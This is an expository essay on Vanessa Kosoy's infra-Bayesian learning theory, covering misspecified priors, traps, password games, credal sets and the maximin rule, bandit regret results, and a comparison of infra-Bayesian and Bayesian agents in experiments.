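Kosoy thinks a wrong prior is a danger for Bayesian predictors too. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, she points out that Blackwell and Dubins's theorem requires a prior that covers the truth, and that without one, Bayesian forecasts have no general guarantee. Guarantees like Shalizi's require ergodicity, which she finds unrealistic because physical systems settle into a stable long-run pattern only at thermodynamic equilibrium, and everything interesting happens before then.

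Kosoy's contrast between predicting and acting concerns what theorists have proved so far about learners whose hypotheses are all false. A predictor can still predict nearly as well as the best of those hypotheses on any data, whereas *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* finds only scattered results for agents.

She also thinks that an agent in the real world cannot avoid misspecification. To use a hypothesis, an agent must be able to compute with it, so its hypotheses have to be simpler than the agent. But the world contains the agent, and often other agents just as complex. If Alice and Bob each try to predict the other by simulation, the computation never ends. Unlimited computing power does not remove the problem. AIXI considers every computable environment, but AIXI is not computable, so a world containing a second AIXI lies outside its prior.

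A reader of *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* doubted that a learner has to simulate its hypotheses. Suppose a learner must work out which of two functions it faces. One gives the size of a network's largest group of points that are all linked to each other, and the other gives the size of the largest group with no links between its points. Both are very hard to compute for large networks, but the learner can ask about a network of n points that are all linked, where the first function gives n and the second gives 1. The reply was that the example works but such cases are contrived, and that no class of hypotheses that people can write down and a computer can learn is likely to contain an exact description of the universe. Even after identifying the function, the learner in the example also remains unable to predict its value for most large networks.

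In 2018, Kosoy had listed this problem, which she calls irreflexivity, as one of four flaws in AIXI. Another was traps, and a third was AIXI's assumption that nothing in the environment can alter the agent's program. She treats such damage as a kind of trap, because the agent cannot leave the damaged state, so experiencing it once is too late to learn to avoid it. The fourth concerned puzzles in which somebody predicts the agent's choice and rewards the agent based on that prediction. She thought this was less clearly a flaw, because an AIXI that met the same predictor repeatedly could learn which choice earns more reward.

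### Passwords

By 2023 Kosoy had divided the difficulties of proving that an AIXI-like agent does well in its actual environment into three kinds: traps, password games and non-realizability, her term for what happens when none of the agent's hypotheses is true. She attributes the first two to the way such guarantees are usually stated, and suspects that the third is a fault in the agent's design.

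Traps rule out a regret guarantee for any class that contains both a world where an action leads to heaven and one where it leads to hell. Other agents make traps common because they remember what an agent has done to them. Traps also make planning harder. Without an assumption that excludes them, even approximating the Bayes-optimal policy for a small number of deterministic hypotheses is NP-hard, which means no fast general method is known.

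A password game has no traps but can still take an agent impractically long to learn. Suppose a terminal accepts a password of n binary digits, and the agent enters one digit per step. A wrong password clears the screen, and the right one gives a reward of 1 per step for as long as the agent chooses to stay. An agent that knows the password can get from any state to any other within 2n steps.

An agent that does not know the password has 2ⁿ possibilities to try, and each failure eliminates only one. If all are equally likely, the agent needs (2ⁿ + 1)/2 attempts on average, each n steps long. For n = 20, that is about 10.5 million steps.

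This rules out a kind of regret bound that Kosoy says one might naively expect, which would grow only moderately with the length of the environment's description and the time needed to move between states. One example is √(KDT), where K is the description length in bits, D is the travel time and T is the number of steps. The password adds 20 bits to the description, so if the rest takes 100 bits, K is 120. D is at most 40. After 5 million steps, the bound would be about 155,000. By then the agent has tried at most 250,000 of the 1,048,576 passwords, so there is at least a 76% chance that it has earned nothing, and its expected regret is at least 3.8 million.

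A predictor that gives every password equal weight and watches someone else type has a total regret of at most 20 bits. A designer who excluded traps and accepted exponential search times would still face non-realizability.

### What counts as a trap

In 2018 Kosoy and her readers discussed a panel with two buttons. One button leads to heaven and the other to hell, the agent can't tell which is which, and if it presses neither within a minute it goes to hell anyway. If the agent treats the two possible arrangements as separate hypotheses, no policy has low regret under both, as with the doors to heaven and hell.

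Suppose that a fair coin inside the panel decides which button leads to heaven. There is then only one environment, and even someone who knew it perfectly could expect at most 1/2. Pressing either button therefore has an expected regret of 0, and the panel contains no trap. Yet the agent has the same mixture ξ as before, presses the same buttons and goes to hell just as often.

Kosoy concludes that what counts as a trap depends on how the prior is divided into hypotheses. The designer decides which uncertainty to treat as subjective (a gap in the agent's knowledge) and which to treat as objective (chance in the world). Regret includes only losses caused by subjective uncertainty. A designer could therefore remove every trap under this definition by merging all hypotheses into a single random environment, but doing so would not make the agent safer.

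This also complicates the assumption that real-world agents learn enough to avoid each danger before they meet it. Kosoy notes that the assumption concerns the prior as a whole, so no one can check it one environment at a time.

### A good prior instead of a guarantee

One reader thought that neither arrangement of the panel should be excluded and that the mistake was to demand guarantees. The reader preferred an agent like AIXI, which has a fixed, well-chosen prior and does well on average but isn't guaranteed to do well everywhere. The reader argued that people avoid catastrophes such as nuclear war by reasoning about them, and that testing them is out of the question. A Thompson sampler that gave 5% weight to the hypothesis that nuclear war is beneficial would have a 5% chance of starting one at each draw. Kosoy suggested that an agent could set such a hypothesis aside before acting on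 it, but she had no formal version of this idea.

Her main reply was that doing well on average over imagined worlds does not explain success in this one. Evolution selected humans for gathering berries and escaping lions, yet they went on to write software and design rockets. This suggested to her that intelligence comes with some guarantee that holds across environments. The reader answered that evolution had selected a prior that worked from among many, but granted that the existence of a simple prior that works in our universe needs an explanation.

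Kosoy also objected that Bayesian agents with simple priors often do very badly in particular worlds, a failure she calls Bayesian paranoia. If an agent finds it plausible that lifting its left arm will send it to hell, it never lifts the arm and so never learns otherwise. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior works the same way, but Kosoy's hypothesis is simple enough to arise without a specially built machine.

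Here too, a small weight on hell stops the agent from lifting its arm only if it would gain little by doing so. A simple prior should also give a similar weight to the hypothesis that lifting the arm leads to heaven. The two hypotheses cancel out for an agent that earns 0.5 per step. An agent that already earns 0.9 has 0.9 to lose and 0.1 to gain, so it keeps its arm down unless lifting it has some other benefit.

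Paranoia is a reason to distrust a fixed prior, but guarantees have a drawback too, because an agent that must do well in every environment has to test the lever. Kosoy tentatively answered in 2018 that humanity has survived partly because a small group can rarely ruin things for everybody, which makes each life a little like a separate trial. The reader thought nuclear weapons had made this untrue. I think the reader has the stronger case here, since Kosoy herself drew a gloomy conclusion about the risks of AI from her hypothesis.

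### Two meanings of "dogmatic"

Kosoy says on AXRP that Bayesian agents have a "dogmatic belief" that the world has low computational complexity. This is a different problem from Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior. All of a real Bayesian agent's hypotheses are fairly easy to compute, so the agent assigns probability 1 to the world being fairly easy to compute. If the world is more complex, the prior is misspecified and no observation can correct it. This misspecification can harm a predictor as well as an agent.

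Leike and Hutter's prior gives the truth a positive weight, so evidence could correct it and it does little harm to a predictor. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls a prior "non-dogmatic" if every hypothesis in the class has positive weight. By that definition, the prior that Leike and Hutter call dogmatic is non-dogmatic.

### Hypotheses that leave things out

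An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. Kosoy's simplest example is the set of distributions that give an event a probability between 0.3 and 0.45. A larger example is the set of all distributions over infinite bit sequences that make every second bit 0 with certainty. The other bits can be anything, even a sequence that no program could output. A set of distributions is a credal set if it is closed and convex, which means that it includes its boundary and every mixture of its members.

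The agent follows the maximin rule, scoring each policy by its lowest expected reward across the set and picking the policy with the highest score. Adding the mixtures and the boundary to a set does not change these scores, so requiring them does not affect which policy the agent picks.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates the rule with a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds red and black balls in equal numbers, and another holds them in unknown proportions. A bet pays 100 dollars if the drawn ball has the chosen colour. People typically value red and black equally within each urn but pay less for either bet on the second urn. No single probability q of drawing red from the second urn explains this, because the two bets would be worth 100q and 100(1 − q) dollars. These add up to 100, so they cannot both be worth less than 50. If q can lie anywhere between 0.4 and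 0.6, each bet on the second urn has a worst-case value of 40 dollars, compared with 50 for each bet on the first.

An ideal predictor can learn some partial regularities with ordinary hypotheses, so the even-bits example is weaker evidence for the need for sets than it may seem. In 2011 Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved that a version of Solomonoff's predictor learns that every even bit is 0, whatever the odd bits are. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* reports this result and adds that the question is still open if the even bits are random with a fixed bias. Nobody has shown that an agent can learn partial regularities in the same way.

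### The guarantee

Write Φ for a set of environments and V(μ, π), as before, for the value of policy π in environment μ. The best reward that any policy can guarantee under Φ is

M(Φ) = max over π of [min over μ in Φ of V(μ, π)].

In 2018 Kosoy called a class of such hypotheses learnable if there is a policy π_γ for each discount factor γ such that, for every Φ in the class,

M(Φ) − [min over μ in Φ of V(μ, π_γ)] → 0 as γ → 1.

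The same way of choosing policies must therefore work for every hypothesis, once the agent cares enough about the future to spend time learning. If each Φ contains a single environment, M(Φ) is that environment's optimal value, and the condition reduces to the ordinary definition of a learnable class.

If the true environment μ belongs to Φ, the agent's value in μ is at least its value in the worst member of Φ, and that worst-case value comes arbitrarily close to M(Φ). The agent gets this guarantee without a hypothesis that describes μ completely.

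Several hypotheses can be true at the same time, and the agent benefits from the most informative one. Suppose a safe lever gives a reward of 0.35, and a second lever, which the agent can leave at any time, gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.45. If this is the only hypothesis, the agent can be sure of no more than 0.35. If the class also contains the true hypothesis that the probability is exactly 0.45, the agent must come close to 0.45.

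The agent can also put a prior on its hypotheses and maximise the weighted average of their worst cases. Hutter's one-line proof still applies, and shows that if some policy falls short of M(Φ) by at most Δ for every Φ, the agent falls short by at most Δ/w(Φ), where w(Φ) is the weight of Φ. Infra-Bayesianism thus makes it easier for a prior to contain a true hypothesis, but a small weight on that hypothesis can delay the agent as much as before.

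### Keeping a plan

Bayes' rule does not combine with the maximin rule in an obvious way, as another of Ellsberg's urns shows. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. One ball is drawn, and an agent wins 1 if it is yellow. Otherwise, the agent is told that the ball is not yellow and must bet on red or black.

Before the agent learns anything about the ball, its best plan is to bet on black, which wins with any black or yellow ball and so has a 2/3 probability of winning. A plan to bet on red has only a 1/3 probability of winning in the worst case, when there are no yellow balls. After hearing that the ball is not yellow, the agent applies Bayes' rule to each distribution in its set. Red now has a probability of at least 1/3, while black's could be 0, so the agent abandons its best plan and bets on red.

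The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by storing, for each distribution, the reward the agent would have expected in the branch that did not happen. Here that reward is the probability of yellow, and the agent adds it to the value of every option. Betting on black is again worth 2/3 under every distribution, while betting on red can be worth as little as 1/3, so the agent keeps to its plan. Unlike under Bayes' rule, the agent's beliefs after an observation now depend on its rewards and on what it would have done had it observed something else.

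### Omega's bet

Brittany Gelb uses a bet to show how the two kinds of agent differ. Omega, a very good predictor, has two yes-or-no questions, each with a 1/2 probability of a yes answer, and asks the agent one of them. The agent can decline or answer, gaining $1.10 if it is right and losing $1 if it is wrong.

Bob is a Bayesian who assumes that Omega's choice of question has nothing to do with whether he will get it right. He expects 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1 = +0.05 dollars and accepts. Omega knows the answers and foresees Bob's, so it asks a question he will get wrong unless he would get both right, which has a probability of 1/4. His true expectation is 0.25 × 1.1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475 dollars.

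Ingrid, the infra-Bayesian, has a credal set that contains every way Omega might choose. Whatever answers she plans to give, she loses on average under some member of the set. Declining is worth 0 under every member, so she declines.

Bob's trouble depends on his prior giving no weight to what Omega is doing. Suppose the bet is repeated and he gives a weight of one in a million to the hypothesis that he wins only a quarter of the time. The evidence for this hypothesis grows by an average of 0.19 bits per round, so it becomes as probable as his original view after about 106 rounds. By then he has lost about 50 dollars, and he soon stops betting. Gelb acknowledges this solution, but it requires Bob to accept an odd causal link between his answers and Omega's choice.

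Ingrid's refusal also depends on how much Omega can foresee. Kosoy points out that under the maximin rule a random choice can be strictly better than any fixed one. If Ingrid answered by tossing a coin Omega could not predict, she would be right half the time whichever question Omega asked, and would gain 0.05 dollars per round.

### Traps remain

The guarantee holds only for learnable classes. A single environment counts as a set with one member, so a class that contains heaven and hell as separate hypotheses is no more learnable than before. Kosoy says on AXRP that guarantees of this kind usually assume the agent can reverse its mistakes, and she treats irreversible ones as a separate question.

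Putting both worlds into one set changes the lever agent's behaviour but does not solve its problem. The risky lever's worst case is now 0, so the agent takes the safe lever and earns 0.5 forever. It avoids hell and no longer has weights to get wrong. But M(Φ) is also 0.5, so the agent's regret is 0 by definition, even in the world where the risky lever leads to heaven and would have earned it 1. As with the panel, regret is low because what counts as regret has changed.

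Kosoy has sketched one way to make progress on traps themselves. The agent starts with actions that all its hypotheses agree are safe, uses them to learn which other actions are safe, and repeats the process. She sums this up as optimism where uncertainty is easy to resolve and pessimism where it is hard to resolve. The approach helps only if safe experiments reveal the dangers, which they don't in the example of the two levers. Even checking whether a given prior is learnable is NP-hard in general.

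### Too much good luck

Some useful classes are learnable. In an infra-bandit, each action has its own credal set for the next observation, and nothing carries over between steps. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* proves that any class of infra-bandits is learnable by an agent that plays the action with the best average reward so far and tries the others less and less often. An opponent can make a bad action look good only by giving the agent high rewards for it. Kosoy has proved a similar result for problems with finitely many hidden states, if the agent can always get from any state to any other.

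The same essay nevertheless calls the general guarantees "pretty weak". Recall the agent that takes the worse of two actions for as long as its observations alternate. Suppose this action adds a loss of 1 per step, a bad observation adds a loss of 3, and the agent's actions do not affect its observations. If a hypothesis allows any sequence of observations, its worst case is a bad observation at every step, for a loss of 3 per step. When the observations alternate and the agent takes the worse action, its average loss is only 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 per step. The flaw therefore barely affects the agent's worst-case loss, and the agent has almost no regret. Under narrower hypotheses that treat each step alike, chance soon breaks the pattern and the agent stops taking the worse action. But if the observations alternate forever, the agent loses 2.5 per step when it could have lost 1.5.

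A hypothesis can prevent such a flaw without describing the world exactly. Suppose that bad observations come at every step whose number has no square factor above 1, such as 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7. These make up 60.8% of all steps, and no hypothesis with finitely many states captures the pattern. A simple hypothesis can specify only that steps divisible by 4 or 9 are good and leave the other 66.7% unspecified. In the worst case it allows, a sensible agent loses 3 × 0.667 = 2 per step. An agent that took the worse action whenever it saw the square-free pattern would lose 3 × 0.608 + 1 = 2.82 per step. Its regret under the simple hypothesis would be 0.82 per step, so an agent that learns this hypothesis cannot have the flaw. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives no comparable protection unless it predicts the pattern itself.

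Hypotheses that account for most of the good things that happen are hard to find. The essay describes an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns and expects the worst from everything else. Once things go better than any of its hypotheses allows, the guarantee no longer applies, and the agent may touch the stove.

An obvious repair is to add hypotheses that limit the agent's average bad luck, but it is hard to choose the period to average over. Any fixed period fails if runs of good and bad luck keep getting longer, as they did with the doubling coin. Averaging over the agent's whole life makes the hypotheses depend on how long it expects to live, and then the class may not be learnable. One such hypothesis might be that the stove can burn the agent on at most half the steps in its expected life, and turns things to gold after that. The agent could test this only by spending half its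 life touching the stove. And false promises in Morse code can still mislead an infra-Bayesian agent with a contrived prior.

### Bandits with incomplete hypotheses

Stronger results exist for bandits, where actions do not affect the rewards available later. In the setting of Kosoy's 2024 thesis, each arm has a fixed credal set unknown to the agent. In each round, an opponent sees which arm the agent chose and picks any distribution from that arm's set. The agent's regret is how far its reward falls short of what it could have guaranteed if it had known all the sets.

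One of her examples is a town with two sets of traffic lights. People from a residential area drive either to the beach or to the cinema, and both routes cross a third road. The agent can learn the average number of leisure trips and the average traffic on the third road, both of which are fixed. The hypotheses don't specify how the leisure trips divide between beach and cinema, which depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights themselves.

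At a light that is red for r minutes and green for g, a driver waits r²/(2(r + g)) minutes on average, or 15 seconds if r and g are both 1. Shorter waits on the way to the beach don't help in the worst case if they lengthen the waits on the way to the cinema, because everyone may decide to go to the cinema.

Ordinary bandit theory does not fit this example because the split between the two routes follows no fixed distribution, and a small change in the lights might change the drivers' behaviour abruptly. Kosoy's algorithm adapts a standard rule that favours the arm with the highest plausible reward. Its regret over N rounds grows like √N, up to logarithmic factors, and in some cases only like log N. She also proves lower bounds for special cases. The tradeoff is that regret is measured against a weaker, worst-case benchmark, so if the beach is popular all year, the agent may never exploit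 this.

The thesis leaves reinforcement learning, where actions change the state of the environment, to later work. In 2025 Appel and Kosoy published an infra-Bayesian decision-estimation theory that covers both bandits and reinforcement learning with finitely many states. Its upper and lower bounds on regret together determine which classes an agent can learn at a rate that is a power of time. The theory does not address how much computation the agent would need.

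### A working agent

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe what they call the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. A credal set has infinitely many members, but the program stores only its corners because they are enough to find the worst case. For each corner, it also stores a weight and the reward expected in branches that did not happen. With a single corner, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four test bandit problems.

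In one experiment, an agent chooses between two arms. The first gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities may change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4 per step. At worst, the first arm's expected reward is 0.7 and the second's is 0.4, so the agent loses 0.3 per step compared with the better arm. A Bayesian agent that is certain the first arm is better can lose 0.5. Neither agent learns anything in this experiment. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm.

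Their main experiment does involve learning. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The published regrets imply that this chance was 1% per pull and that each run had 100 pulls. Both kinds of agent learn the arms' probabilities by Bayes' rule. The Bayesian agents also assign a prior probability to the risky world, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worse of the two worlds.

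| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior weight on risky | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian | 0.99 | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian | 0.01 | 609.6 | 65% |
| 99% | Thompson sampler | 0.01 | 595.2 | 64.5% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.4 | 1.5% |

Where most worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent matches a Bayesian with the right prior and does far better than one with a bad prior. Where most worlds are safe, it loses nearly as much as it could, because it works out which arm yields more and then avoids it. The most it can lose in a run in a safe world is 100 × 0.4 = 40.

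Aryal and colleagues call the prior of 0.01 misspecified, but it is only badly weighted, since it gives the risky world a positive weight. Every agent in the experiment has the true world among its hypotheses, so we can learn little from the result about non-realizability, the problem that infra-Bayesianism was meant to solve. The "trap" is also temporary, since an agent that has lost 1,000 can switch to the other arm.

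Caution here doesn't require credal sets either. Once a Bayesian knows which arm gives the higher reward, it expects 0.7 − 10p from that arm, where p is its weight on the risky world, and 0.3 from the other, so it avoids the dangerous arm if p is above 0.04. A Bayesian with p = 0.5 would also have been cautious, and would have done just as badly in the safe worlds.

The program also chooses correctly in Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box according to its forecast of the agent's choice. The agent knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so the problem tests its decision rule, not its learning. The program handles only problems with finitely many outcomes, small sets of hypotheses and no state that carries over between steps. Aryal and colleagues add that its regret still grows in proportion to time.
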